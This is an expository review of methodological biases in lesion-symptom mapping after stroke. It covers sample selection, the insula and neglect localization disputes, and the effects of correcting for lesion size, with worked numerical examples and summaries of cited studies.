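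Some studies deliberately recruit only patients with damage to one hemisphere. *Benchmarking machine learning models in lesion-symptom mapping for predicting language outcomes* (2025) used only people with a single left-hemisphere stroke, because language depends mainly on the left hemisphere in most people. De Haan and Karnath accept this restriction when the research question concerns only that hemisphere, but the results then cannot rule out a contribution from the other hemisphere.

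The benchmark also excluded lacunar strokes, which are small and deep. These strokes can damage deep tissue while sparing the cortex above it, so they help separate the effects of deep and cortical damage. In the 2026 simulations, the maps matched their targets best in the basal ganglia, pons and cerebellum, which small strokes of similar shape often damage.

Samples that include both hemispheres can still differ in stroke severity between the two sides. In van Grinsven and colleagues' sample, the left-sided strokes were considerably smaller than the right-sided ones, probably because patients with severe aphasia could not take part. Comparing the two sides in such a sample means comparing mild left-hemisphere strokes with a wider range of right-hemisphere ones.

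### What the large databases contain

The British PLORAS database (Predicting Language Outcome and Recovery After Stroke) is one of the largest resources for mapping language, with data on more than 3,000 people. *The Effect of Age on Post‐Stroke Language Outcomes* (2026) reports that PLORAS recruited them through a national research network, stroke groups, conferences and word of mouth. These routes favour people well enough to join a group or hear about a study.

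*Precision‐Optimised Post‐Stroke Prognoses* (2025) analysed 1,367 PLORAS participants. Two thirds were men, and the average age at stroke was 56. The 959 patients in the 2026 simulations, whose scans came from routine care, had an average age of 72.5, and almost half were women. These differences matter because age and sex can correlate with both the site of damage and the test scores.

The PLORAS participants in that analysis were tested almost four years after their stroke on average. Some had recovered by then, and their scores count as evidence that the tissue they lost was not needed. De Haan and Karnath describe a 2016 test of this effect by Karnath and Rennig. Scores and scans from soon after the stroke located the target areas precisely, while late scores hardly detected them. Late testing is suitable for studying which damage leaves a lasting deficit.

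Intensive studies lose patients in other ways. *Determinants of brain network resilience after stroke* (2025) began with 172 patients from a widely used St. Louis cohort. It excluded 58 for missing data, 15 for unclear or two-sided lesions, and 24 for excessive head movement in the scanner, leaving 75.

Routine hospital scans come closer to the full range of strokes. *Brain disconnections link structural connectivity with function and behaviour* (2020) used anonymised scans from 1,333 patients at University College London Hospitals, with ethical approval to use them without individual consent. It describes the sample as representative, limited mostly by who could safely tolerate an MRI scan. However, Moore, Jenkinson and colleagues (2023) cite an estimate that 19.9% of patients with a recent stroke cannot have MRI, for reasons including reduced consciousness, agitation and metal implants.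 Hospital archives also seldom hold detailed scores for language or memory, since those require the patient's cooperation. Researchers therefore often have to choose between a representative set of lesions and a good measure of the deficit.

Restricting a sample to patients with MRI scans can also reduce power. In the 2026 simulations, MRI-only samples averaged 130 patients, compared with 506 for CT-only samples, and their lesions were about half as large. Half of the MRI-only analyses produced a significant result, compared with 72% of the CT-only ones. Most of the scans came from British hospitals, which tend to reserve MRI for small or complicated strokes, so the gap may be narrower elsewhere.

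### Samples chosen by symptom

Suppose a hospital sees 100 strokes in one vascular territory, 80 of which damage region R, and R has nothing to do with a certain symptom. If 25 of the patients have the symptom, about 20 of those 25 will have damage to R. If R did matter, the count might be higher, but anything from 16 to 24 would be unremarkable by chance alone. Studying only the 25 affected patients therefore cannot show whether R matters.

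In the same example, the symptom does depend on another region, S. Strokes damage S in only 20 patients, and 15 of them have the symptom. The other ten patients with the symptom have damage to other tissue it depends on.

| | Symptom (25 patients) | No symptom (75 patients) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to R | 20 (80%) | 60 (80%) | 0 points |
| Damage to S | 15 (60%) | 5 (7%) | 53 points |

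An overlay of the affected patients' lesions would point to R, and only a comparison with unaffected patients reveals S. The unaffected patients must have strokes in the same territory. Healthy volunteers have no damage to either region, so comparing against them would give differences of 80 points for R and 60 for S, which would again point to R. Comparing against patients with strokes in another territory would produce much the same error. De Haan and Karnath therefore recommend including every suitable patient who arrives during a fixed period, with or without the deficit. This removes the error from selection but not the error from correlated damage.

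Lesion overlays reveal little about a symptom, as two studies illustrate. *Structural correlates of aphasia severity, cognitive impairment, and outcome after stroke* (2026) studied 72 people with aphasia after left-hemisphere strokes. Their lesions overlapped most in areas including the insula, the putamen and the operculum, the cortex that covers the insula. Van Grinsven and colleagues studied stroke patients not selected for aphasia, and the overlap peaked in the same three structures, but mainly on the right. The disputed claim that the insula has a role in speech began with an overlay of this kind.

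Measuring the severity of the symptom does not fully solve the problem if everyone in the sample has it. *Partial least squares multimodal analysis of brain network correlates of language deficits* (2025) reduced a group of 107 people with left-hemisphere strokes to 86 by removing those without aphasia or without complete scans. In the naming example above, keeping only impaired patients would remove the 20 with damage elsewhere. The patients with frontal damage would average 55 and those with temporal damage 35, so temporal damage would appear to improve naming by 20 points. This would happen because everyone left with an intact temporal area would have a deficit from frontal damage.

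A sample can exclude both the least and the most impaired patients. The 76 participants in *The lesion correlates of impaired content word fluency during spoken discourse* (2026) all had aphasia, and each had to be able to name at least one picture. Applying both restrictions to the naming example would leave averages of 30 for frontal damage and 35 for temporal damage, putting the two areas in the wrong order.

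### When spared patients have the deficit too

A lesion analysis can miss a critical site even when the comparison group is well recruited. If an ability depends on several sites, damage to one weakens the measured effect of the others, as it did with the two halves of area A. Gajardo-Vidal, Lorca-Puls and colleagues looked for this effect in 359 right-handed PLORAS participants with left-hemisphere strokes (*How distributed processing produces false negatives in voxel-based lesion-deficit analyses*, 2018). They averaged each person's scores for naming pictures aloud and in writing, and controlled for lesion size and for scores on tests of articulation, comprehension, meaning and handwriting. The remaining differences in naming scores should mostly reflect difficulty in finding words.

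The first analysis found one temporal and one frontal region. Gajardo-Vidal and colleagues then counted how many patients were impaired on both naming tests:

| Damage to the two regions | Patients | Impaired |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly frontal | 68 | 18 (26%) |
| Mostly temporal | 23 | 10 (43%) |
| Extensive in both | 71 | 48 (68%) |
| Partial | 70 | 13 (19%) |
| Little or none in either | 127 | 9 (7%) |

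Most people with extensive damage to only one of the regions had scores in the unimpaired range on at least one of the two naming tests, so these highly significant results came from a minority of the patients. Some of the others may have recovered, since testing was on average five years after the stroke. The impaired patients in the mostly frontal and mostly temporal groups also had lesions that extended well beyond the significant region. The data therefore cannot show that damage to either region alone is enough to cause the deficit.

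The second analysis removed the 232 patients with more than a quarter of either region damaged. Among the remaining 127, it found a new site in the front of the left putamen. This site had fallen far short of significance in the full sample, where 37 patients had the deficit despite a largely intact putamen. The exclusions removed 31 of those 37 from the comparison group, and the strength of the association (its Z score) rose from 2.26 to 3.91, even though the sample was about a third of its former size. A third analysis, without the patients who had putamen damage, found no further sites.

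The study is better evidence for the general problem than for a role of the putamen in naming. Of the 13 remaining patients with putamen damage, only three had the deficit, compared with six of the other 114, and the result disappeared when those three were excluded. Each of the three had a lesion of at least 20 cubic centimetres, and even the smallest extended into neighbouring deep structures and white matter. The putamen is among the areas that strokes damage most often, so its damage could have accompanied the deficit without causing it. Gajardo-Vidal and colleagues found no excess of false positives in simulations with no true effect, but such simulations cannot show whether a real association is due to damage to the putamen or to its neighbours.

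### Tumours and head injuries as a check

A disease that spreads differently through the brain can test whether a stroke map reflects the brain's functions or its arteries. Van Grinsven and colleagues compared their 147 stroke patients with 196 patients about to have awake surgery for glioma, a common type of brain tumour. Both groups learned a list of words and named as many words as they could from a category or beginning with a given letter. The tumours were much larger than the stroke lesions, with a median volume of 66.5 cubic centimetres. Only 21.8% of the brain's voxels were damaged in at least three patients from each group.

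In the tumour group, poor memory for the word list was associated with damage around the left hippocampus, which other evidence ties strongly to memory. The stroke group had too little damage there to test, so a map from those patients alone could not have identified perhaps the most important site. In the stroke group, immediate and delayed recall scores were most strongly associated with damage to the left putamen, but a follow-up comparison of patients with and without putamen damage found no significant effect, which makes that result doubtful.

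The stroke and tumour groups shared no significant voxels on any test, even where both had enough damage to analyse, though damage to some of the same white matter tracts was associated with poor scores in both. Chance explains part of the mismatch, because the main maps used a threshold that did not correct for multiple testing and many voxels had low power. But the disease also seems to matter. In several left-hemisphere areas, tumour damage was associated with worse animal naming, but stroke damage was not. Tumours can disrupt tissue beyond their visible edge, and the outlines in this study included swollen tissue that may still have worked. The direction of the difference varies across studies. In an older comparison that van Grinsven and colleagues cite, 17 tumour patients did better than stroke patients with lesions in similar places.

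Agreement between stroke and tumour maps is stronger evidence than agreement between two stroke maps, because the two diseases bias the maps differently. Disagreement is harder to interpret, since it may come from bias due to the arteries, bias due to the tumours, or too few patients. Head injuries cause another pattern of damage, but much of it is invisible on scans, and most patients take their tests long after the injury, when recovery has weakened the link between damage and deficit.

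De Haan and Karnath found that almost 10% of the lesion studies they counted pooled patients with different diseases. Pooling fills gaps in coverage, but at many voxels nearly all the patients with damage may have the same disease, so adjusting for the cause of damage cannot help there. Van Grinsven and colleagues recommend deriving a prediction from patients with one disease and testing it in patients with another.

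## Two disputed localizations: speech and spatial neglect

Neurologists have argued for decades over which damage causes apraxia of speech, a disorder of planning speech movements, and which causes spatial neglect. One side in each dispute places the critical site beside the main path of the middle cerebral artery. The proposed site is the insula for apraxia of speech and the superior temporal gyrus, the uppermost fold of the temporal lobe, for neglect. Univariate maps of stroke damage tend to misplace critical sites towards that artery, so both sites are suspect. They may still be correct, because a function can lie next to an artery.

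### The insula and the planning of speech

People with apraxia of speech know which word they want and have no muscle weakness, but they cannot reliably coordinate the lips, tongue and larynx to say it. Their errors vary from one attempt to the next, and runs of consonants such as the "gl" in "glisten" are especially hard. Researchers first suspected damage to Broca's area. In 1996 Nina Dronkers instead proposed damage to the superior precentral gyrus of the insula, a very small fold at the upper front of the left insula.

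*A case of pure apraxia of speech after left hemisphere stroke* (Pracar, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023), which Dronkers co-wrote, summarizes her evidence. She compared two groups of patients who had had a left-hemisphere stroke, 25 with apraxia of speech and 19 without it. All 25 had damage to the fold, and none of the 19 did.

Critics replied that strokes of the middle cerebral artery damage this fold so often that the lesions of almost any group of patients would overlap there. The comparison group is good evidence against this objection. Pracar and colleagues point out that the patients without apraxia also had middle cerebral artery strokes, yet their lesions missed the fold. If strokes damaged the fold in half of all patients without apraxia, the chance of it being spared in all 19 would be about 1 in 500,000.

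But the comparison does not rule out collateral damage. Dronkers's counts look like the earlier example of areas A and B without the five patients who had damage to B alone. The fold could plan speech, or the nearby frontal cortex could plan it, if every stroke in the sample that reached the fold also destroyed some of that cortex. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need patients with a damaged fold and an intact frontal lobe, and the counts do not show how many of the 25 had both.

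Argye Hillis and colleagues (2004) selected patients by damage instead of by symptom. They examined 40 people with insular damage and 40 without, all soon after a stroke, and linked apraxia of speech to Broca's area rather than the insula. This design fixes the rate of insular damage at one half, so the insula cannot stand out merely because strokes often reach it. It also measures the share of patients with insular damage who have apraxia, which can differ greatly from the share of patients with apraxia who have insular damage. Suppose that 60 of 100 stroke patients have insular damage, and that 15 of those 60 have apraxia but none of the other 40 do. Only a quarter of the patients with insular damage then have apraxia, even though every patient with apraxia has insular damage.

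Hillis and colleagues also used a scan that measures blood flow. After a stroke, some tissue stays alive but receives too little blood to work, and a scan that shows only dead tissue misses it. If a blocked artery destroys the insula and leaves Broca's area alive but without enough blood to work, researchers using an ordinary lesion map will attribute the speech problem to the insula. But the insula is many times larger than Dronkers's fold, so a lesion can damage the insula and leave the fold intact. Comparing the two groups of 40 is therefore a weak test of her claim.

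### Evidence since the first two studies

Pracar and colleagues also describe a study by Richardson and colleagues in which the answer depended on the analysis. In 26 patients with both aphasia and apraxia of speech, the lesions overlapped most in the middle of the insula. But in a regression that considered damage to four regions together, two in the insula and two in Broca's area, damage to the rear part of Broca's area best predicted the apraxia. This supports Hillis's interpretation, though not decisively, because the regression was stepwise. It selected predictors one at a time, and when two regions are usually damaged together, a few patients can determine which one is selected.

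Pracar and colleagues defend the insula's role in speech by citing a VLSM study of 33 patients by Baldo and colleagues that also implicated the insula. They argue correctly that VLSM accounts for how often strokes damage each area, but it ignores which voxels strokes damage together, so Baldo's study shares the main weakness of the 1996 comparison.

Patients with apraxia of speech and no other language problem are better evidence, because their lesions are sometimes small enough to separate the candidate sites. Tomaiuolo and colleagues reported four such patients with damage to the precentral gyrus of the left insula. Broca's area was intact in all four, so the disorder does not require damage there. Pracar and colleagues describe a new patient, a 67-year-old man, who is less informative because his lesion covered the disputed fold and parts of the inferior frontal, middle frontal and precentral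 gyri, and partly damaged two fibre tracts.

Other patients show that the disorder does not require insular damage either. *Speech apraxia and oral apraxia* (2021) examined 137 people with recent left-hemisphere strokes. Twenty-eight had both apraxia of speech and oral apraxia, a similar difficulty with mouth movements other than speech, and their lesions mostly involved the insula. Only two patients had apraxia of speech without oral apraxia, and both had frontal lesions that left the insula intact. These two cases show that an intact insula does not guarantee normal speech planning in the days after a stroke, but they cannot establish where speech planning usually takes place.

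Evidence from outside lesion mapping is also difficult to reconcile with a central role for the insula in planning speech. Woolnough (2019) used electrodes inside the brain to record activity during speech and found little in the insula before articulation began, when planning has to happen.

Much recent work favours a third candidate, the precentral gyrus, which lies just behind Broca's area and contains the motor cortex. A study led by the neurosurgeon Edward Chang found that a network centred on the middle of this gyrus arranges speech sounds into words (UCSF, 2025). Pracar and colleagues also mention a patient who developed apraxia of speech after surgeons removed a tumour from a neighbouring part of the frontal lobe. Surgical damage does not follow vascular territories, so this case adds a kind of evidence that another stroke study could not.

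The latest stroke maps include all three candidates. In *Mapping the path to degeneration* (2025), VLSM linked more severe apraxia to damage in ten regions, including the precentral gyrus (z = 5.39), the rear part of Broca's area (4.31), the posterior insula (4.39) and the rest of the insula (3.48). The superior longitudinal fasciculus, a white matter tract, had the highest score (5.55). As with areas A and B, these scores cannot be used to rank the regions as causes.

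The choice of regions can also determine the result. *Four dimensions of naturalistic language production in aphasia after stroke* (2024) mapped effortful, slow and badly articulated speech. A voxel-by-voxel analysis linked it most clearly to the basal ganglia, the white matter beside them and the lower precentral gyrus. A region-based analysis found only a frontoparietal area, but it included no deep structures, so it could not have found the basal ganglia.

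In *Mapping of critical prosodic and phonetic networks in post-stroke apraxia of speech*, Kurteff, Walker and colleagues (2025) studied 127 people with left-hemisphere strokes, about half of whom had apraxia of speech, and looked for sets of regions instead of a single site. They scored prosody (rhythm and rate of speech) separately from phonetics (distorted sounds). After choosing candidate regions, they tested how well damage within each combination of regions predicted the scores of patients left out of the calculation. Prosody depended more on upper sensory and motor cortex, and phonetics more on the lower part, with some overlap. Parts of the insula appeared in many of the combinations that predicted phonetic scores.

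Of the combinations of regions tested, 13,162 (40%) predicted prosody better than lesion size alone did, and 5,631 (17%) did so for phonetics. So many sets of regions fit the same patients that the data cannot single out one. The evidence now favours several contributing sites, probably including the precentral gyrus, and gives little support to the insula as the sole centre of speech planning.

### Spatial neglect: temporal or parietal?

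Neglect usually follows damage to the right hemisphere. Patients turn their eyes and head to the right, search mostly on that side, and overlook people and objects on their left, often without realizing it. Until 2001 most researchers attributed neglect to damage in the lower rear part of the right parietal lobe, although others had reported it after damage confined to the lower frontal lobe.

Karnath, Ferber and Himmelbach (2001) challenged this view in *Spatial awareness is a function of the temporal not the posterior parietal lobe*, arguing that the critical tissue was in the right superior temporal cortex, matching the site already known in monkeys. As *Cortical and subcortical anatomy of chronic spatial neglect following vascular damage* recounts, they compared 25 patients with neglect and 25 without by subtracting one group's lesion overlay from the other's. This improved on the early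 parietal studies, which had judged scans by eye without such a comparison. According to Relias Media's *Spatial Awareness*, a commentary published at the time, the neglect group had 6.9 times as much damage to the superior temporal gyrus and no comparable excess in the inferior parietal lobe.

The study's most disputed choice was to exclude patients who had lost part of their visual field. This was reasonable because a patient who cannot see the left side may appear to neglect it. But the fibres that carry visual information run through the back of the brain, so strokes that reach the parietal site often damage them too.

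Suppose that 20 patients have neglect from parietal damage and 20 from temporal damage. Suppose also that 12 of the parietal patients and 2 of the temporal patients have lost part of their visual field. Excluding everyone with field loss leaves 8 parietal and 18 temporal patients. An overlay of the remaining lesions would show temporal damage more than twice as often as parietal damage, although the two were equally common causes of neglect in the original group.

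Karnath and colleagues replied by examining eight more patients with right-hemisphere strokes, four of whom had both neglect and visual field loss. Those four had damage further back, at the site the older studies had named. But patients with field loss and no neglect had damage in the same posterior tissue, which suggests that this damage explained the field loss and not the neglect. The reasoning is good, but groups this small cannot show that parietal damage plays no part in neglect.

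In *The anatomy of visual neglect*, Mort, Malhotra and colleagues (2003) used high-resolution MRI to study 35 patients with right-hemisphere strokes, some in the middle cerebral artery territory and others in the posterior cerebral artery territory. Earlier studies had mostly relied on coarser CT images, with slices 8 to 10 mm thick.

| | Karnath and colleagues (2001) | Mort and colleagues (2003) |
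|---|---|---|
| Patients | 25 with neglect, 25 without | 35, with and without neglect |
| Selection or territory | No visual field loss | Middle or posterior cerebral artery strokes |
| Proposed site | Superior temporal gyrus | Angular gyrus and parahippocampal region |

All the patients with neglect after middle cerebral artery strokes had damage to the angular gyrus, in the lower parietal lobe, but only half had damage to the superior temporal gyrus. Among the patients with posterior cerebral artery strokes, all of those with neglect and none of those without it had damage to the parahippocampal region, on the inner side of the temporal lobe.

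These results are stronger evidence against the superior temporal gyrus than for the angular gyrus. If neglect occurs in patients whose superior temporal gyrus is intact, damage to that gyrus cannot be necessary, whatever the correlations between lesions. Damage shared by every patient with neglect is weaker evidence, since strokes may often hit that tissue anyway. The parahippocampal result also shows that findings depend heavily on which arteries a study samples. A study confined to middle cerebral artery strokes would include very little damage to that region and could not have found it.

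### Two critical areas that look like a third

Mah and colleagues asked whether correlated damage could explain the disagreement. They chose two areas that earlier work had linked to neglect: Brodmann area 39, roughly the angular gyrus, and Brodmann area 44, at the back of the lower frontal lobe. Using their 581 stroke scans, they assigned an invented deficit, with 90% probability, to each patient whose lesion had destroyed at least 20% of either area. The rule did not take damage to the superior temporal gyrus into account.

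They then tested each voxel separately with Fisher's exact test. Most of the resulting cluster lay outside both areas, and its centre was in the region of the superior temporal gyrus, in a different lobe from either area. The two true areas correspond to A1 and A2 in the earlier example, and the temporal tissue between them corresponds to B, because strokes that damage either area often damage that tissue too.

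The simulation shows that the map of Karnath and colleagues could have come from two sites elsewhere, but not that it did. Mah and colleagues say that their result does not imply that areas 39 and 44 are critical. A temporal map would favour the two-area explanation only if two such areas were more likely to produce it than a critical site in the temporal gyrus itself. Mah and colleagues did not report that comparison, and a true temporal site could presumably also produce a temporal map.

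The simulation also differed from the original study in using patients not selected for field loss and in testing each voxel instead of subtracting overlays. For display, Mah and colleagues kept a fixed number of the strongest voxels, based on the size of the two areas. A different cut-off might have moved the centre of the cluster.

Their rule is also somewhat at odds with the data from Mort and colleagues. If frontal damage alone can cause neglect, some patients with neglect should have an intact angular gyrus, but none of the 14 patients with neglect after a middle cerebral artery stroke did. Even if 19% of all such patients had an intact angular gyrus, though, a sample of 14 would include none of them about one time in 20. The data therefore limit how common purely frontal neglect can be, but they don't rule it out.

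Larger studies still produce maps that fit either explanation. *Comprehensive voxel-wise, tract-based, and network lesion mapping reveals unique architectures* (2023) examined egocentric neglect, in which patients miss things on one side of their own body. For neglect of the left, it found a cluster of 40.2 cubic centimetres centred in the rear of the right superior temporal gyrus and extending into the posterior parietal cortex, the junction between the temporal and parietal lobes, and the cortex covering the insula. Either a critical site in the temporal gyrus or several sites around it could produce this map.

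Karnath later moved away from a single site. In *The anatomy of spatial neglect*, Karnath and Rorden (2011) describe a densely connected network that includes the inferior parietal lobe, the superior and middle temporal cortex with the underlying insula, and the lower outer part of the frontal lobe. The network covers the cortical sites around the middle cerebral artery that both sides of the dispute had proposed. *Disconnectomics to unravel the network underlying deficits of spatial exploration and attention* (2022) extends the idea to damaged connections. It identifies several hubs, including the temporal pole (the front tip of the temporal lobe), which lesion maps of neglect have rarely shown.

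### What the arteries explain and what the clinic explains

Researchers in the neglect dispute did not always measure the same disorder, so statistics cannot explain all of their disagreement. In some tests, patients find and cross out targets scattered over a page, and in others they mark the middle of a line. Karnath and Rorden cite a study in which 40% of patients with the core signs of neglect bisected lines normally. Several studies link poor line bisection to damage further back in the brain, and Karnath and Rorden see signs of the same division in the results of Mort and colleagues. Results from a sample diagnosed partly by line bisection would therefore tend to point to the parietal lobe.

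Verdon and colleagues gave a set of tests to 80 patients with right-hemisphere strokes. Poor performance on crossing-out tasks was associated with frontal and temporal damage, while poor line bisection was associated with damage further back in the brain. Since both lesion maps came from the same patients, the layout of the arteries alone cannot explain why the maps differ. The tests must also differ in some way, although correlated damage may still have displaced both maps.

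The timing of testing also matters. In figures that Karnath and Rorden report, about two thirds of patients with neglect soon after a stroke had recovered when retested 1.3 years later, so a late study would count them as unaffected. Early testing has a different weakness, because structural scans miss tissue that is alive but short of blood. In patients with neglect after strokes deep in the right hemisphere, blood-flow scans often show such tissue in the cortex, at the sites in the proposed network. A map of dead tissue alone would attribute their neglect to the deep structures.

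Correlated damage could therefore plausibly explain why researchers found a temporal site when frontal and parietal damage may also matter. The choice of tests probably explains part of the shift towards the parietal lobe, and the parahippocampal site appeared because Mort and colleagues included patients with strokes in the territory of a second artery. Excluding patients with field loss was a clinical decision, but it also changed which lesions entered the analysis.

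The diagnosis is less secure for speech. Pracar and colleagues note that clinicians have used at least 23 labels for speech production problems and still confuse apraxia of speech with dysarthria, in which weak muscles distort speech. One study of five supposedly pure cases found that lesions overlapped most in motor and premotor cortex, but four of the five patients also had weakness of the face or mouth. Another study, of 22 patients, linked the disorder to the precentral gyrus, but it based the diagnosis on listening to conversation and repetition, without counting errors. Most patients also have aphasia, so it is hard to tell whether an error comes from planning movements or choosing sounds.

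Dronkers studied people long after their strokes, while Hillis and colleagues examined theirs within days. Apraxia of speech can disappear quickly as swelling goes down, so Hillis's group probably included people who would not have been diagnosed with it a year later. Both findings may be correct for the patients studied if damage to Broca's area often causes a brief disorder and damage to the insula, or to tissue beside it, often causes a lasting one.

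The layout of the arteries explains why the insula appears in so many lesion overlays of people with apraxia of speech, but not why individual cases with small lesions conflict. Evidence from a single lesion that spares the insula or Broca's area does not depend on correlations across a group. The conflicts must come from differences in diagnosis or timing, or from living tissue that had stopped working, or else damage in more than one place must be able to cause the disorder.

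## What the usual corrections do

Before publishing a lesion map, researchers usually adjust for lesion size, exclude voxels where few patients have damage, and use a stricter significance threshold to account for the number of tests. The simulations by Mah and colleagues did not adjust for lesion size and required very few patients to have damage at a voxel. Critics objected that real studies take more care and that the simulations therefore made VLSM look worse than it is. The three corrections address different errors, and only the adjustment for lesion size takes any account of damage elsewhere in the brain.

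### Why lesion size is ambiguous

In the earlier notation, the lesion size of patient $i$ is $s_i=\sum_j x_{ij}$, the number of damaged voxels. Most deficits are worse in patients with larger lesions. Sperber explains in his thesis that a larger lesion is more likely to damage tissue critical to the symptom, and that size itself is not the cause. Lesion size can therefore be a proxy for harmful damage outside the voxel being tested, which an analyst would like to hold constant. But the sum also includes the critical voxels, so it can reflect the effect the analyst is looking for.

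Suppose 20 patients have large lesions of 100 cubic centimetres and another 20 have small lesions of 20 cubic centimetres. Every large lesion destroys region C, and no small lesion touches it. On a test where higher scores are worse, the patients with large lesions all score 50 and the others all score 10. The tested ability might depend on C alone. Alternatively, every cubic centimetre of damage might add half a point wherever it falls, and C might be tissue that only large strokes reach.

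The usual way to control for lesion size is to fit a straight line that predicts scores from size, then map the residuals, the part of each score that the line does not explain. Here the line fits every patient exactly, so the residuals are all zero and the map is empty.

| What causes the deficit | True effect specific to C | Estimate ignoring size | Estimate after removing size |
|---|---|---|---|
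| Damage to C only | 40 points | 40 points | 0 points |
| Any damage, in proportion to its volume | 0 points | 40 points | 0 points |

Correcting for lesion size erases a true effect if region C is critical, but without the correction, C falsely appears critical if any large lesion impairs performance. The scores and scans are identical in both cases, so no statistical method can distinguish them without data from patients with small lesions in C or large lesions that spare it. *Metric comparison of connectome-based lesion-symptom mapping in post-stroke aphasia* (2024) found a similar problem in 50 people. Many of its measures of damaged connections correlated so strongly with lesion size that it could not attribute a symptom to the lost connections rather than to the overall amount of damage.

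In most samples the correlation is weaker, and it is possible to work out what each analysis would find. Suppose a patient's score is $\beta x+\gamma s$ plus random noise, where $x$ records damage at the voxel being tested, $\beta$ is the specific effect of that damage, and $\gamma$ is the effect of each unit of lesion size. Let $r$ be the correlation between $x$ and $s$, and let $d$ be the difference in average lesion size between patients with and without damage at the voxel. In a large sample, the estimated effect is then

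| Analysis | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| No adjustment for size | $\beta+\gamma d$ |
| Size removed from the scores only | $\beta(1-r^2)$ |
| Size removed from the scores and from the voxel's damage values | $\beta$ |

Without adjustment, any voxel damaged mostly by large lesions shows a spurious effect of $\gamma d$. Removing lesion size only from the scores eliminates that term but shrinks the true effect. If $r$ is 0.9, only 19% of it remains. Removing size from both the scores and the voxel data gives an unbiased estimate, but the standard error grows by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-r^2}$, which is about 2.3 when $r$ is 0.9, so a true effect may not reach significance.

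All of this assumes that damage elsewhere matters only through its total volume. Its location usually matters too, so two patients with equally large lesions can have very different amounts of harmful damage, and adjusting for lesion size cannot make them comparable.

### The test by Sperber and Karnath

Sperber and Karnath (2017) examined the critics' objection in *Impact of correction factors in human brain lesion-behavior inference*. They repeated the simulation approach on the real lesions of 274 stroke patients, with each simulated deficit depending on a single site. They removed voxels damaged in fewer than 5% of the patients, regressed lesion size out of the deficits, and measured how far the resulting map lay from the true site.

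The earlier simulations had found an average displacement of about 16 mm. With the corrections, it was 11.5 mm. Sperber concludes in the thesis that earlier work had overestimated the bias and that corrected maps are more valid. Both conclusions are reasonable, but more than two thirds of the displacement remained. Sperber and Karnath also used the lesions alone to calculate how damage at each voxel was associated with damage at the others, and could predict the displacement from this. They therefore agreed with Mah and colleagues about the cause of the error and disagreed mainly about its size.

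Xu and colleagues object that an error of 11.5 mm can still put a function in the wrong lobe, and that a correction that helps when a deficit depends on one site may not help when it depends on two or more. They also argue that the 5% rule lowers the average error without making the rest of the map more accurate. It does this by excluding tissue far from the main arteries, which strokes rarely damage and where errors tend to be large.

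The displacement measure may have further exaggerated the benefit of the corrections. Larger clusters tend to have larger displacements, so any adjustment that shrinks the clusters by weakening the associations will tend to reduce displacement, even if it removes critical and irrelevant voxels alike.

Xu and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that the residuals are uninterpretable because Sperber and Karnath used ordinary linear regression on deficits that were either present or absent. Logistic regression would have been the more natural choice, since a straight line can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. The residuals still show how each patient's outcome differs from what the line predicts from lesion size. However, if the true relationship is curved, some of the effect of lesion size stays in the residuals.

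### Which tissue the adjustment penalizes

The more basic objection is that lesion size varies with location. Nachev argued in 2014 that lesions reaching the cortex are generally larger than those confined to deep tissue, so adjusting for size biases the results against the cortex. He expected the adjustment to increase the error.

Xu, Nachev and colleagues used the same 581 lesions to estimate how the odds of damage at each voxel rose with lesion size. The relationship varied greatly across the brain and tended to be strongest at the outer edge of the cortex and along the borders between vascular territories, which small strokes seldom reach.

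Suppose damage has the same true effect at two voxels, but correlates with lesion size at 0.7 for a voxel on a territorial border and at 0.2 for a deep one. The formula for removing size from the scores shows that the analysis keeps 51% of the effect at the border voxel and 96% at the deep one, so the effect would look larger at the deep voxel. Removing size from the damage values as well would make the two estimates equal on average, but the border voxel would still have a larger standard error and a smaller chance of reaching significance.

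Xu and colleagues add that lesion size is a single number and cannot undo a distortion that arises from the whole spatial pattern of lesions. Two lesions of 50 cubic centimetres can lie in different territories, and their size does not show which other tissue was destroyed. They accept that size is a crude guide to collateral damage and that correcting for it might reduce the error at some voxels, but they expect it to increase the error at most voxels.

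A simulation by Inoue and colleagues (2014) used the lesions of 351 patients from a registry in Iowa and assumed that damage to one critical region caused the deficit. The centre of the detected region was on average about 2 cm from the true one, usually shifted toward tissue that more patients had damaged, and it fell in a different anatomical region 87% of the time. Adding lesion size to the VLSM analysis did not reduce the error. This result contradicts the claim that adjusting for size reliably improves localization, but it does not support Nachev's prediction that the adjustment would only make localization worse.

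### Why no single rule fits every deficit

The 2026 simulations by Moore and colleagues compared regression on lesion size with a gentler method called direct total lesion volume control. This method leaves the scores alone and gives each damaged voxel a value of $1/\sqrt{s_i}$ instead of 1, where $s_i$ is the size of the lesion. Damage in a lesion of 4 cubic centimetres then counts five times as much as damage in a lesion of 100. Small lesions get more weight because they leave fewer places where the lost function could be. If a patient loses an ability after a stroke that destroyed the whole middle cerebral artery territory, the critical tissue could be anywhere in that territory.

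With no adjustment, 96.8% of the significant voxels lay outside the true target. Regression reduced this to 95.9%, and direct control to 94.4%. Direct control also raised the average share of the target that the maps covered from 42% to 49%, but it produced a significant result in only 57.5% of analyses, compared with 70.2% without adjustment. The true gains may be smaller, because the unadjusted group included all the analyses of yes-or-no deficits, which were generally less accurate.

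These results count against the strongest version of Nachev's argument. In the simulations, each deficit depended only on how much of one small sphere the lesion had destroyed, so lesion size had no effect of its own. Adjusting for size could therefore help only because size roughly indicated collateral damage, and on average it helped slightly.

DeMarco and Turkeltaub (2018) prefer to remove lesion size from both the scores and the lesion data. *Are visual working memory and episodic memory distinct processes*, which followed their advice, reports that they found this the most effective way to deal with the bias, and stricter than direct control without being too strict. *Neuroanatomy of post-stroke depression* explains that the adjustment also changes what the map means. The adjusted map shows whether damage in an area goes with the symptom more strongly than damage in the rest of the brain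 does, rather than whether it goes with the symptom at all. A researcher could reasonably ask either question, and Moore and colleagues cite DeMarco and Turkeltaub for the view that the choice of method should depend on which one the researcher is asking.

The correction for lesion size should probably also depend on the deficit. Thye and Mirman (2018), in *Relative contributions of lesion location and lesion size*, studied 128 people with aphasia after a left-hemisphere stroke. For each of several language scores, they mapped the critical tissue using 112 of the participants, then measured how much of that tissue each of the other 16 had lost. They repeated this until everyone had been in the group of 16 once. Lesion size was the main predictor of overall aphasia severity and of picture naming. For speech production and speech recognition, size and location together predicted better.

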